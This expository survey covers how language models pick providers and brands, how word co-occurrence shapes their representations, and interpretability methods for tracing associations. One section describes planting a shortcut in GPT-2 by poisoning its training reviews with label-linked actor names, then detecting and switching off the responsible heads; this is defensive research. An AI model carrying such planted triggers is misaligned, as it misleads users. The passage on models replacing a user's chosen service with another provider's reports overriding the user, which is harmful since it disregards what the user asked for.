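Programmers often leave the choice of an outside service to the model. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on 30 kinds of programming task, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. They measured how unevenly the models used different providers with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider appears equally often and approaches 1 when a single provider has all the uses. If one of *n* providers has a share *p* and the others split the rest evenly, the index is

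$$G = p - \frac{1}{n}$$

The median was 0.80, the same as if one of ten providers had 90% of the uses. For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's answers used Google's services.

Market share explains only part of this. In code for cloud hosting, more than 30% of the answers used Amazon, close to its 32% market share, but only 2% used Microsoft Azure, which has 23% of the market. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts asked for "open-source services", and market share among paying customers is a poor guide to what fits that request. Zhang and colleagues recorded which provider's service each model used, but not whether it met the programmer's needs. The models preferred particular providers, and in many cases the preferred provider could be a reasonable default.

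In tasks where the user supplied code that already contained a service, the model overrode that choice in 2.0% of 571,057 answers, replacing the service with another provider's. In one case, a programmer asked Gemini-1.5-Flash to fix some code, and it replaced Dragonfly, a free tool for speech, with a paid Google service.

These replacements don't all reflect a favorite provider. Google was the most common replacement but accounted for only 14.9% of them, and overall the replacements did not match the preferences the models showed when writing new code. Many came from requests to translate Python into Java, and the original service may not have been available in Java.

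Models don't consistently favor their own maker either. Gemini-1.5-Flash preferred Google in 8 of the 15 kinds of task that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all support. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) treats this as an open question for generated code and introduces the VIBENCH benchmark to test it.

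Language models show the same kind of default with programming languages. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) reports a marked preference for Python, both on standard exercises and in code for new projects. Python is a reasonable choice for a short exercise, but the best language for a new project depends more on the project's requirements.

### What a forced choice hides

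A model giving free-form advice has to produce the candidates itself, and it can fail there before any comparison begins. Hallak and colleagues separated the two steps by having Llama-70B list up to 40 products for each request and then choose one. They checked whether the list contained any product that Reddit users had mentioned:

| Product | Lists containing a Reddit product | Model chose one when it was listed |
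|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 95.5% | 47.0% |
| Cars | 76.6% | 26.5% |
| Headphones | 57.1% | 39.3% |

Of the headphone lists, 43% contained none of the products mentioned on Reddit. A forced-choice question that included one of those products would have hidden this. Such percentages aren't error rates, because a Reddit mention doesn't prove that a product is suitable, and some of the mentions were criticisms.

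An omitted product may be one the model knows little about, or one that the request doesn't make probable enough. To look at this, Hallak and colleagues scored a product's name with and without the user's request in the prompt. For a name *a* with *T* tokens, the *lift* is

$$\text{lift}(a) = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p(a \mid \text{with request}) - \log p(a \mid \text{without request})\Big]$$

The median lift for Llama-70B on cars was 0.44, which means that the request made each token of the name about 1.6 times as probable on average. Lift was positive for 55% of the car requests. Lift was much higher for software, where Qwen-80B had a median of 6.25 and a positive lift for 97% of requests.

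For 156 of the car requests, the researchers could compare the lists of recommended cars with lift, which is how much the request raised the probability of the target car's name. The target car was missing from 69 lists, but lift was positive in 28 of these cases. A request can therefore make a product's name more probable without leading the model to recommend it.

Hallak and colleagues caution that lift doesn't show whether a model has learned a product's attributes. A request that mentions snow might raise the probability of "Subaru" because the two words often occur together, even if the model doesn't use any information about all-wheel drive. Lift could also come from a request that already contains the name, or from the slight difference in wording between the prompts with and without the request.

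Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, found the same kind of omission with brands. They asked six GPT, Gemini and Claude models for up to five brands in each of five product categories. Two well-known American brands, Craftsman for drills and L.L.Bean for hiking jackets, never appeared when the prompt named only the product. The researchers then described shoppers whom these brands aim to serve, such as a teacher who wants a tough, affordable jacket for field trips. Finally, they used language from the brands' own marketing. The table gives the share of answers that included the brand:

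| Brand | Product only | Shopper's needs | Marketing language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftsman | 0% | 35.4% | 81.3% |
| L.L.Bean | 0% | 5.4% | 88.5% |

The last column shows that the models had learned about both brands. It doesn't show that they matched a jacket's qualities to the teacher's needs, because marketing phrases often appear next to a brand's name and could lead the models to name it through word-level associations. Leaving out L.L.Bean may not be an error if the five brands in the answer also sell suitable jackets.

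Popularity was a poor predictor of which brands the models recommended. Disney's cruise line is better known than Viking's on the measure that Malthouse and colleagues used, but the models ranked Viking highly and almost never recommended Disney. The best predictor was how often people search for a brand on Google. Fame also did not predict errors in the questions about scientists as simply as one might expect. A brand can be well known, linked to a topic or suitable without being the other two.

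The form of the question can also change which brand a model seems to prefer. *How Language Models Learn Taste* reports that the brand a model names by default made up 89% of its answers at first. When the model instead listed several brands and then picked one, it included its default on the list 83% of the time but picked it only 31% of the time. The paper notes that a random draw from these lists would pick the default about 30% of the time. For coffee, the models' most common default was Starbucks, but their most common pick from the lists was Stumptown, a smaller specialist brand.

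A supplied list of options can also contain a shortcut. Hallak and colleagues gave models one car mentioned on Reddit and four popular alternatives. GPT-5.4 chose the Reddit car 5.0% of the time when the prompt asked for the best car in general, and 59.4% of the time when the prompt included the user's request. This increase is not strong evidence that the model used the request, because always choosing the least popular car on the list would have picked the Reddit car 86.2% of the time.

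Free-form advice can also reveal unsupported assumptions. Hallak and colleagues give the example of a parent who would accept either an SUV or a minivan. If the model writes that the parent needs an SUV and recommends only SUVs, a reader can see that it narrowed the request. A reader couldn't see the same assumption if the model only had to choose between two SUVs.

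## How do these associations get into a model's representations?

Li and colleagues conjecture that category-level associations are "deeply embedded in language model representations." This could mean that the association forms early in training, that it strongly affects the hidden states, or that later training can't easily remove it. Any one of these could be true without the others. For the tire question, researchers would need to show that gas stations and car trouble appear together in training text more often than expected by chance, that the hidden state for "gas station" reflects this, and that altering that part of the hidden state changes the recommendation. Most of what is known about training text and hidden states comes from studies of common nouns, animals and invented capital cities, so applying it to gas stations takes some inference.

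### From counts to vectors

The usual measure of how strongly text links two words is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that a short passage contains both words, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities that it contains each word. If the words are unrelated, $P_{ij}$ equals $P_i P_j$ and the PMI is zero. PMI is the amount by which one word's presence raises the log-probability of the other, so it has the same units as the decision score. The lift that Hallak and colleagues calculated for product names has the same form, with a whole request in place of one word.

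Suppose that out of a million passages, 5,000 contain "gas station", 20,000 contain "car", 10,000 contain "fuel" and 2,000 contain "tire repair" (these counts are invented). The last two columns of the table are explained below it.

| Pair | Passages expected by chance | Passages observed | PMI | Two numbers per word | One number per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas station, car | 100 | 2,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
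| Gas station, fuel | 50 | 1,300 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| Gas station, tire repair | 10 | 13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Car, fuel | 200 | 4,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Car, tire repair | 40 | 800 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Fuel, tire repair | 20 | 26 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

A table like this for a full vocabulary would have billions of cells. A more compact method gives each word a short vector and chooses the vectors so that the *inner product* of any two (multiply the matching numbers and add the results) is close to the pair's PMI. For these four words, two numbers each are enough:

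- gas station: (1.5, 1)
- car: (2, 0)
- fuel: (1.5, 1)
- tire repair: (1.5, −2)

The inner product for gas station and tire repair is 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 × (−2) = 0.25, which almost matches their PMI. The first number in each vector is roughly how car-related the word is, and the second separates fuel from repairs.

If each word can keep only one number, the first is the best choice because it accounts for more of the table. The inner product for gas station and tire repair then rises to 2.25, the PMI they would have if they appeared together in 95 passages instead of 13. The link comes entirely from what the two have in common with "car". Compression can therefore produce an association between a kind of business and a service even when text rarely mentions them together.

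The example only shows how a model could lose the difference between fuel and repairs. Real models represent each word with thousands of numbers, so they don't have to lose it.

It also shows that the counts in such vectors don't record how two words are related, or whether a passage affirms or denies the relation. Gas station and fuel therefore have identical vectors, although one is a place and the other a liquid. A passage warning that gas stations don't repair tires would add to the same count as one claiming that they do.

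PMI can be misleadingly high for rare words. If a word occurs in only one of the million passages, and that passage also contains "gas station", their PMI is 5.3, higher than any in the table. *Lexical Co-occurrence, Statistical Significance, and Word Association* (2010) compared several measures on benchmark word sets and found that PMI did surprisingly poorly, while Ochiai, a less familiar measure, was among the best.

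### How prediction does the counting

Language models don't build a table of counts. Neither does word2vec, a method from 2013 that learns one vector per word by predicting which words appear near each other. But its vectors turn out to be close to those a PMI table would give, as Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain. They work with a related quantity:

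$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_i P_j\right)}$$

This measure is close to PMI when two words appear together about as often as expected by chance. It cannot exceed 2, so a single coincidence involving a rare word can't dominate. It is 1.81 for gas station and car, and 1.98 for the rare word.

A chat model also uses inner products in its final step, where each token's logit is normally the inner product of the final hidden state and that token's *unembedding vector*. If "car" is 20 times as likely as usual in passages about gas stations, a model must raise the word's log-probability by about 3 in those passages to predict well. Training therefore adjusts the hidden state and the vector for "car" until their inner product is large enough, without anyone having to label gas stations as car-related.

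The resemblance to word2vec is limited because a word2vec vector is the same in every sentence, while a language model's hidden state for "gas station" can change with the rest of the prompt. A model could in principle represent the station as a place for fuel in one question and as a place without a mechanic in another.

### Categories as directions and branches

Researchers describe how a model represents categories in a few overlapping ways. Words of one kind may form a *cluster*, with vectors closer to each other than to those of other words. A category may also correspond to a *direction*, so that moving a hidden state along it makes the model more likely to produce words from that category.

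In 2025, Park and colleagues proposed a geometry for categories that contain other categories. According to Nava and Wyart's account, the vector for "bird" should consist of the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at right angles to it. Moving from bird to fish would then change the kind of animal without changing the probability that the model refers to an animal at all. Park and colleagues' test takes the difference between the narrower concept's vector and the broader one's, and checks that it is roughly perpendicular to the broader one's:

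$$\cos\left(v_{\text{bird}} - v_{\text{animal}},\; v_{\text{animal}}\right) \approx 0$$

They found approximately this pattern in language models. It is tempting to conclude that models have a special mechanism for handling categories.

Nava and Wyart argue that word counts alone are enough to produce it. They use WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific, and assume that words fewer steps apart in it appear together more often. This holds on average in their data, and the relation is close to exponential. For one set of organism words, they fit

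$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235 d}$$

where *d* is the number of steps between two words and *f* is the average value of *M*.

They prove that vectors built from such a curve separate broad groups before narrow ones. Take the seven words organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish. The strength of a direction (its eigenvalue) indicates how much of the variation among the vectors it accounts for. For the direction that separates bird from fish, which are two steps apart, the strength is

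$$f(0) - f(2) = 1.97 - 0.17 = 1.80$$

The same calculation gives about 2.71 for the direction that separates all the plant words from all the animal words, because six words contribute to it instead of two. A representation with room for only a few directions keeps the difference between plants and animals but loses the one between birds and fish. The one-number version of the gas station example lost the difference between fuel and repairs in much the same way.

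To test this on real vectors, Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word. They compared the leading directions predicted by the fitted curve with those in word2vec vectors and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Both matched the predictions considerably better than versions with shuffled words. Nava and Wyart also ran Park and colleagues' right-angle test on artificial vectors made only from the fitted curve. The angles were close to 90 degrees, as they were in Gemma, though not exactly 90. So the right angles are real, but they aren't evidence of a dedicated mechanism for categories.

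This may not extend to gas stations with two-word names, because Nava and Wyart kept only words with a single meaning and a single token in Gemma's vocabulary. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) raises the same objection to Park and colleagues' method, giving the example of Babe Ruth as a baseball player, and instead studies such names across a model's intermediate layers. Those layers are also a better place to look for something that might affect a recommendation, since the model uses the unembedding vectors only at the last step.

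A more basic difficulty is that WordNet is taxonomic, while the link between gas stations and cars is thematic. In Nava and Wyart's model, the chance of two words appearing together is

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \left[\, C(d_{ij}) + \varepsilon_{ij} \,\right]$$

where *C* depends only on their distance in the hierarchy and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over. A business and a vehicle are far apart in the hierarchy but often appear together, so most of their link would be in $\varepsilon$, which the theory treats as noise. The theory explains well how a model could come to represent gas stations and tire shops as similar businesses. For the association with cars, the simpler account from PMI is the relevant one.

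### Do a model's associations match its hidden states?

In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the words a model associates with each other also have similar hidden states. They used eight open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 5,000 common English nouns and two tasks from psychology. In *forced choice*, a model was given a cue word and 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to the cue. Each cue went through 313 rounds, enough to pair it with every other noun once. In *free association*, the model wrote five words it associated with the cue, and repeated this 126 times per cue. The two tasks took over 17.5 million trials in total.

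Two cues counted as similar in behavior if they led to similar patterns of responses. To measure similarity inside the model, Schiekiera and colleagues took the hidden states of the cues at every layer after the embeddings, subtracted the average over all words, and calculated the cosine between each pair. They then correlated the two kinds of similarity over 500,000 pairs of words. For comparison, they did the same with word vectors from two older systems and with the hidden states of the other seven models.

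| Compared with a model's hidden states | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other models | 0.74 |
| Its own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.20 |
| Its own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT word vectors | 0.11 |

The forced choices are clearly related to the hidden states, but a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18% of the variation. The match is also weak for individual words. On average, only one of the five nouns closest to a cue by forced choice was also among the five closest by hidden state.

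The figure for free association may be low because similarity is hard to estimate from free responses, not because spontaneous associations have little to do with hidden states. Free responses can be any word, so two cues seldom share many of them. In forced choice, every cue is compared with the same fixed vocabulary.

The best-matching layer depended on how the researchers obtained the hidden states. When the prompt focused on the word, for example by asking what it means, the match with forced choice was best about 30% of the way through the network. When they averaged the word's hidden states over 50 ordinary sentences, the best layers were about 72% of the way through. In a 32-layer model, these depths correspond to roughly layers 10 and 23. By this measure, no single layer holds a model's associations.

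A model's hidden states resemble those of other models much more than they reflect its own word associations. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted the hidden-state similarity of held-out words, the older word vectors and the other models explained 56.9% of the variation on average. Adding the model's own associations raised this only to 58.7%. The most likely reason is that all eight models learned from similar text. If so, an association between gas stations and car trouble is probably common to most models, whoever made them.

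Other evidence suggests that the associations a model produces are not always thematic. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) compared the associations that three models and people gave for 40 emotionally charged Slovenian words. The overlap with people's responses was 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18% for Llama 3.3 and 14% for a model adapted to Slovenian, while two groups of people typically overlap by no more than 40%. The models tended to give near-synonyms of the same part of speech. For "dangerous", they gave words like "risky", while people also gave "dog" and "man". The study used only 40 cues, all emotional, so the results may not apply to places and services. But a shortcut from tires to gas stations would need a thematic link, which people made more readily than the models did in this study.

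### When the associations form

Some developers release *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used checkpoints from Pythia, a set of research models, and OLMo 3, a more recent open model, to see what the models learned first.

Researchers tested grammar with pairs such as "I love books" and "I love book", checking when the correct form became more likely. To test meaning, they compared each test word's embedding at every checkpoint with its embedding at the end of training.

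| | Pythia | OLMo 3 (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Total training text | 300 billion tokens | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Grammar starts to improve | By about 100 million | No checkpoints this early |
| Grammar levels off | 1–10 billion | 10–100 billion |
| Embeddings start to settle | Well after 1 billion | Not reported |
| Embeddings level off | After 100 billion | About 2 trillion |

In both cases, word forms came well before stable embeddings. On this evidence, word meanings are not among the first things a model learns.

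The timing is harder to interpret. OLMo 3's embeddings took about 20 times as much text to level off as Pythia's, but both leveled off roughly a third of the way through training. When embeddings settle may therefore depend more on the training schedule than on how much text about a word the model has been trained on. Similarity to the final embedding also has to reach its maximum at the last checkpoint, whatever the model has learned.

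An association can already be present while the embeddings are still moving. If the vectors for "gas station" and "car" rotate together during training, both can move far from where they started while their inner product stays the same. To find out when this association forms, researchers would have to track the inner product across checkpoints.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested associations more directly with 144 word puzzles. Each puzzle has three clues, and the answer is a word that goes with all of them, such as "chair" for rocking, wheel and high. Both families of models did poorly. For the "chair" puzzle they favored "rock", which nearly repeats a clue. For way, ground and weather, whose answer is "fair", they favored words such as "air", "snow" and "sky".

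The researchers attribute such answers to words that often occur together in training text. The answers look like thematic associations. For example, "sky" for "weather" resembles "gas station" for "tire". But the researchers infer this cause from examples and give no counts from the training text. Co-occurrence should also favor some of the right answers, since "rocking chair" and "high chair" are common phrases. The models had learned only to continue text, so they may also have failed to follow the instructions.

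In one of the grammar tests, the correct word after "Smiles indicate" is "happiness", but the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters preferred "happy". The versions with 410 million, 1 billion and 12 billion parameters got it right. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues propose that the 6.9-billion version had learned the link between "smiles" and "happy" so strongly that it was misled, while the 12-billion version could combine the link with the grammatical rule. This explanation is little more than a guess because it rests on one sentence, but the result suggests that a larger model can be more prone to an association than a smaller one.

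Co-occurrence may also matter most early in training. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) studied models trained on speech directed at children, with separate tokens for things in the child's surroundings and for the words people say. It measured how much easier a word became to predict when the matching thing was present. At first, the improvement followed how often the two tokens had appeared together. Later improvements diverged from those counts, which suggests the models had begun to use something more than co-occurrence. An association learned early could therefore influence the finished model less than a richer representation learned afterward.

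### Co-occurrence and facts

For the tire question, it matters whether the model has learned a fact or only a co-occurrence. "Gas station" and "tire" can appear together in text without the model learning whether gas stations repair tires.

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) separated co-occurrence from factual association by teaching models 20 pairs of invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One set of training texts, called Narrative, stated each fact directly in ten different wordings. The other, called Referencing, conveyed it indirectly. In an example with real cities, the text gives London, Paris and Rome a color each, then says that the capital of France has the same color as Paris. Since all three cities appear in the passage with France, a model can't learn the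 capital just from which names occur together.

After this extra training, the researchers calculated two ratios, illustrated here with the same real cities:

$$\text{comparison} = \frac{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital of France is})}{p(\text{London} \mid \text{The capital of France is})}$$

$$\text{negation} = \frac{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital of France is})}{p(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital of France is not})}$$

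A model that has learned the fact should have high comparison and negation ratios. After Narrative training, the comparison ratio was high but the negation ratio was close to 1, so the models gave the right city about the same probability whether or not the sentence contained "not". This resembles the scientist questions, where a model could choose Einstein for a description that ruled him out. After Referencing training, both ratios were high.

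The two kinds of training gave almost the same accuracy on simple questions, but very different results on questions that required using the fact in another way:

| Type of question | Llama 3 8B, Narrative | Llama 3 8B, Referencing | Gemma 7B, Narrative | Gemma 7B, Referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% | 53.1% | 98.8% |
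| Reversed (which city has the lion?) | 52.5% | 97.5% | 49.9% | 92.5% |
| Comparing two cities' animals | 65.0% | 84.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| Combining two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% | 36.2% | 81.2% |

A larger model did no better with Narrative text. Llama 3 70B got 42.5% on multiple choice and 35.0% on combining two facts.

A model can answer a direct question perfectly and still be unable to use the answer in a slightly different task. This makes it harder to interpret answers to the probe questions that Hu and colleagues used to check whether a model had the facts it needed. A model may answer a short question correctly because it has learned which words go together, without having the fact in a form it can apply.

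### Where the two are stored

Zhang and colleagues then restored the parameters from before the extra training, one layer at a time, and checked which answers the model lost. Answers to direct questions depended on changes in the middle layers after training on Narrative text, and on changes in the lowest third of layers after training on Referencing text. Answers to multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third in both cases. They conclude that models store co-occurrence mainly in the middle layers and usable facts in the lower ones.

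This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the model and observed the effect. It also led to a partial remedy for the laboratory problem. They trained Llama 3 8B on Narrative text, reset the upper two-thirds of the layers, and trained it again on the same text. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%.

The location can vary, however. When the researchers trained only the lower layers from the start, multiple-choice accuracy was 51.2%, slightly worse than with ordinary training. They think the model learned the co-occurrences in the lower layers instead. The division between layers therefore describes where this kind of training tends to put each kind of knowledge, and shortcuts aren't necessarily stored in the middle layers.

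The two texts may also differ in more than co-occurrence. Referencing passages list several candidates and require the reader to match one to a description, which is good practice for multiple-choice questions. The advantage of Referencing text was smaller with real facts recently added to Wikipedia. On questions that combined several facts, Llama 3 8B scored 74.6% with Referencing text and 61.3% with ordinary statements.

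These experiments also differ from the gas station case in how the model learns the facts. Zhang and colleagues taught a few dozen facts, each in a handful of fixed wordings, to models that had already finished their main training. Gas stations appear in a huge variety of contexts in the main training text, including some in which a character has a puncture and finds nobody there to help. That variety may teach the model a fact it can use where ten similar sentences would not. But people rarely write down what a business doesn't do, so far more text may support the association with cars than supports the exception.

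These layers also can't be matched with those from the word-association study. Schiekiera and colleagues looked for the layers where similarity between words best fits a model's choices, while Zhang and colleagues looked for the layers whose parameters changed when a model learned something new. A parameter in a low layer can affect the hidden states of every layer above it.

### Similar vectors, different answers

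Even if researchers found "gas station" and "tire repair" unusually close together in a model's hidden states, that wouldn't show that the closeness causes the bad recommendation. Schiekiera and colleagues likewise caution that their own results are correlational.

The reason is that the answer depends on how later parts of the model use a hidden state as well as on what it contains. Imagine that a model represents each business with two numbers, one for how car-related it is and one for whether it repairs tires. The gas station is (3, −1) and the mechanic is (2, 2). Two invented models have exactly these vectors but give the numbers different weights when they choose:

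| | Weight on car-related | Weight on repairs tires | Gas station | Mechanic | Decision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | −2 |

Model A recommends the gas station and Model B recommends the mechanic. The two vectors are the same in both models, so any measure of their similarity would give the same result. Model A also represents the fact that the gas station doesn't repair tires, but gives that fact no weight.

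Conversely, two businesses can have very different hidden states overall and still be interchangeable for a given recommendation. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, and a cosine combines all of them, but the recommendation could depend on just a few. Preparing the vectors differently, such as by subtracting the average vector first, also changes the cosine but not the model's answer.

Schiekiera and colleagues propose changing or removing particular internal values and checking whether a model's associations change as predicted. A similar test for a recommendation would reduce the car-related part of the hidden state for "gas station" and check whether the decision score falls. In the example, halving that part would lower Model A's score from +1 to −0.5 and switch its answer to the mechanic, but the answer would still not depend on whether either business repairs tires.

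## How does an association reach the answer inside the network?

To find out whether the car-related part of a hidden state affects a recommendation, researchers need to know which parts of the network use it. The final hidden state is a running sum that includes the output of every attention head and MLP layer. An answer's logit is the inner product of that state with the answer's unembedding vector, so the logit is also a sum, with a term for each head and each MLP layer.

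### The decision score as a sum

Let *e* be the embedding of the last token in the prompt, $a_{l,h}$ what head *h* in layer *l* adds at that position, and $m_l$ what that layer's MLP adds. If *d* is the unembedding vector for "gas station" minus the one for "mechanic", the decision score is

$$s = e \cdot d + \sum_{l,h} a_{l,h} \cdot d + \sum_{l} m_l \cdot d$$

The first section gave a made-up case in which the gas station had a logit of 4.2 and the mechanic 3.0. Suppose that the model has only two heads and one MLP layer. Head A copies information from "gas station" to the end of the prompt, and head B copies it from "tire":

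| Part | Adds to gas station | Adds to mechanic | Effect on decision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Head A | 2.1 | 0.6 | +1.5 |
| Head B | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| MLP layer | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 |
| Total | 4.2 | 3.0 | +1.2 |

Head B favors the mechanic, but head A and the MLP layer together outweigh it.

The formula leaves out *layer normalization*, which rescales the hidden state before the model computes the logits, so the terms add up exactly only if researchers hold the scale fixed. The formula also counts only direct effects. Later layers use the output of earlier ones, so if the MLP layer contributes its +0.5 only because of head A's output, head A is responsible for +2.0 in total.

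### Removing a part or copying one in

*Ablation* means switching off part of the network and measuring how the answer changes. Without head A, the score in the example falls to −0.3, or to −0.8 if the MLP layer's contribution disappears too. The model recommends the mechanic in both cases.

Setting a head's output to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so researchers often replace the output with its average over many prompts. Ablating a head can also make it look less important than it is, because later heads sometimes compensate for the loss.

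*Activation patching* copies an internal value from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient. Suppose the score for the gas station is +6.0 when the driver needs fuel and +1.2 when the driver has a puncture. If copying one hidden state from the fuel run into the puncture run raises the score to +3.6, the patch has transferred half of the difference:

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{recipient}}}{s_{\text{donor}} - s_{\text{recipient}}} = \frac{3.6 - 1.2}{6.0 - 1.2} = 0.5$$

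This locates information more precisely than ablation does, but the patch copies every difference between the two states, including any effects of one prompt being longer or more polite. *Path patching* is a narrower version that lets the copied value reach only chosen later parts of the network, so researchers can separate direct effects from indirect ones.

### A shortcut planted in movie reviews

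Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used path patching to trace a shortcut that they had planted in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They fine-tuned the model to label two-sentence excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative. In a few of the training reviews, they replaced the actor's name with that of one of two arbitrarily chosen actors. One name, such as Morgan Freeman, appeared only in positive reviews, and the other, such as Adam Sandler, only in negative ones.

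When names were planted in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84.1% with the original actor to 54.3% with the name linked to negative reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews fell from 69.9% to 33.4% with the name linked to positive reviews. The average loss was 33 percentage points, compared with 72 when the names were in 1% of the training reviews and less than one when they were in 0.01%.

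To find the route, the researchers compared each planted name with a neutral name of the same gender and number of tokens. They ran the model on 200 positive reviews containing the negative-linked name and replaced activations with those from the neutral version. Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effect on the label, while the MLP layers had almost none. Further patching, limited to effects that passed through those three heads, showed that the heads depended on MLP layers, mainly the first. Early MLP layers seem to add features to the hidden state of the actor's name, which the late heads, called Label Heads in the paper, then use to shift the output toward one label.

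This route explains only part of the shortcut. When Eshuijs and colleagues copied just this route from a run with the negative-linked name into a run with a neutral name, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%. The name itself lowered it to 63.5%, so the route reproduced 57% of the effect. On negative reviews, where the name raises accuracy, the route reproduced 69% of the effect.

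The paper describes the heads as deciding prematurely, before the model has processed the whole review. GPT-2 works from left to right, so the hidden state at the actor's name can't contain information from later words. The information the heads copy from the name therefore favors "negative" even if everything after the name is praise. But the heads copy it at the end of the prompt, where the model has access to the entire review. The rest of the review can change how much attention they give the name, and strong evidence elsewhere could still outweigh the name's effect.

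### Tracing the push back to a word

*Head-based Token Attribution* (HTA) uses this finding to detect shortcuts. It first selects the set *H* of heads with a large effect on the label. It then gives each token *i* the score

$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{(l,h) \in H} A^{l,h}_{T,i} \times \text{LD}\left(x^{l-1}_i W^{l,h}_{VO}\right)$$

Here $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes from the last position *T* to the token. The product $x^{l-1}_i W^{l,h}_{VO}$ is what the head would copy from the token, and LD is how much this content would favor one label over the other. If 60% of a head's attention goes to an actor's name and the copied content has an LD of −5, the name's score is −3. A word with an LD of −4 but 5% of the attention has a score of −0.2.

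HTA separated planted names from neutral ones about as well as LIME, an older method that runs the model on a thousand or more altered copies of each review. HTA needs only one run, and its scores for the two groups were further apart, which makes it easier to choose a cutoff. In a review without a planted name, HTA gave a high score to the "10" in "4/10", a shortcut that earlier research had found.

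The method identifies the token whose hidden state contains the information, but in longer questions that information may have come from other tokens. For example, a period can get a high score because the model has gathered the meaning of the whole sentence there. In the tire question, the hidden state at "station" could include information about the puncture if the driver has already mentioned it.

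Finally, Eshuijs and colleagues switched the selected heads off:

| Review | Actor's name | Accuracy, heads on | Accuracy, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Linked to negative reviews | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Linked to positive reviews | 31.6% | 61.8% |

The average loss from a misleading name fell from 30 percentage points to 6, and accuracy on the original reviews hardly changed.

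This is good evidence that late attention heads can turn an association into an answer. It is weaker evidence about gas stations. An actor's name has no bearing on whether a review is positive, so a model can ignore it without losing anything useful, but the heads that link gas stations to cars may also help a model direct drivers to fuel. The planted shortcut was also unusually easy to locate. When the names were rarer in training, more parts of the network were involved, and the most important head no longer distinguished planted names from neutral ones.

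### Several routes to one answer

Earlier studies of factual recall found a similar split between the roles of MLP layers and attention heads. In 2022, Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a factual prompt, then restored the model's internal values one at a time. Restoring the middle MLP layers at the subject's last token helped considerably in recovering the right answer. In 2023, Geva and colleagues found that MLP layers add many attributes to the subject's hidden state, and attention heads then extract the one needed to complete the prompt. If recommendations work this way, MLP layers may add fuel, cars, snacks and an air pump to the hidden state for "gas station" before the model selects anything. The error could come from a missing attribute or from heads that extract the wrong one.

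A statement in the prompt can compete with a fact the model has learned. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick tested this in 2023 with prompts that named the wrong capital for a country. Some attention heads promoted the learned capital and others promoted the one in the prompt, and the researchers could shift the model's answer by scaling the output of a head. The same kind of competition arises when a driver mentions that the station has no mechanic, except that the statement in the prompt is then true.

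An association can reach the answer through many more than two routes. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues describe how language models do simple sums with many small heuristics. A single neuron may respond only when the result falls in a certain range, and it then raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. The model picks the right number because more of these neurons raise its logit than raise any other number's. A recommendation could similarly come from dozens of weak links to cars, roads, repairs and nearness, none of which researchers could single out as the shortcut.

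Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing work found a model using both an association and a chain of reasoning to answer the same question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then for Austin. (A *feature* is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can interpret.) Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, so the intermediate step affected the answer. But the researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the state. Both routes led to Austin, and the answer alone would not have revealed either of them. The researchers' diagrams come from a simplified replacement for the model, so they checked the main claims by intervening on the original.

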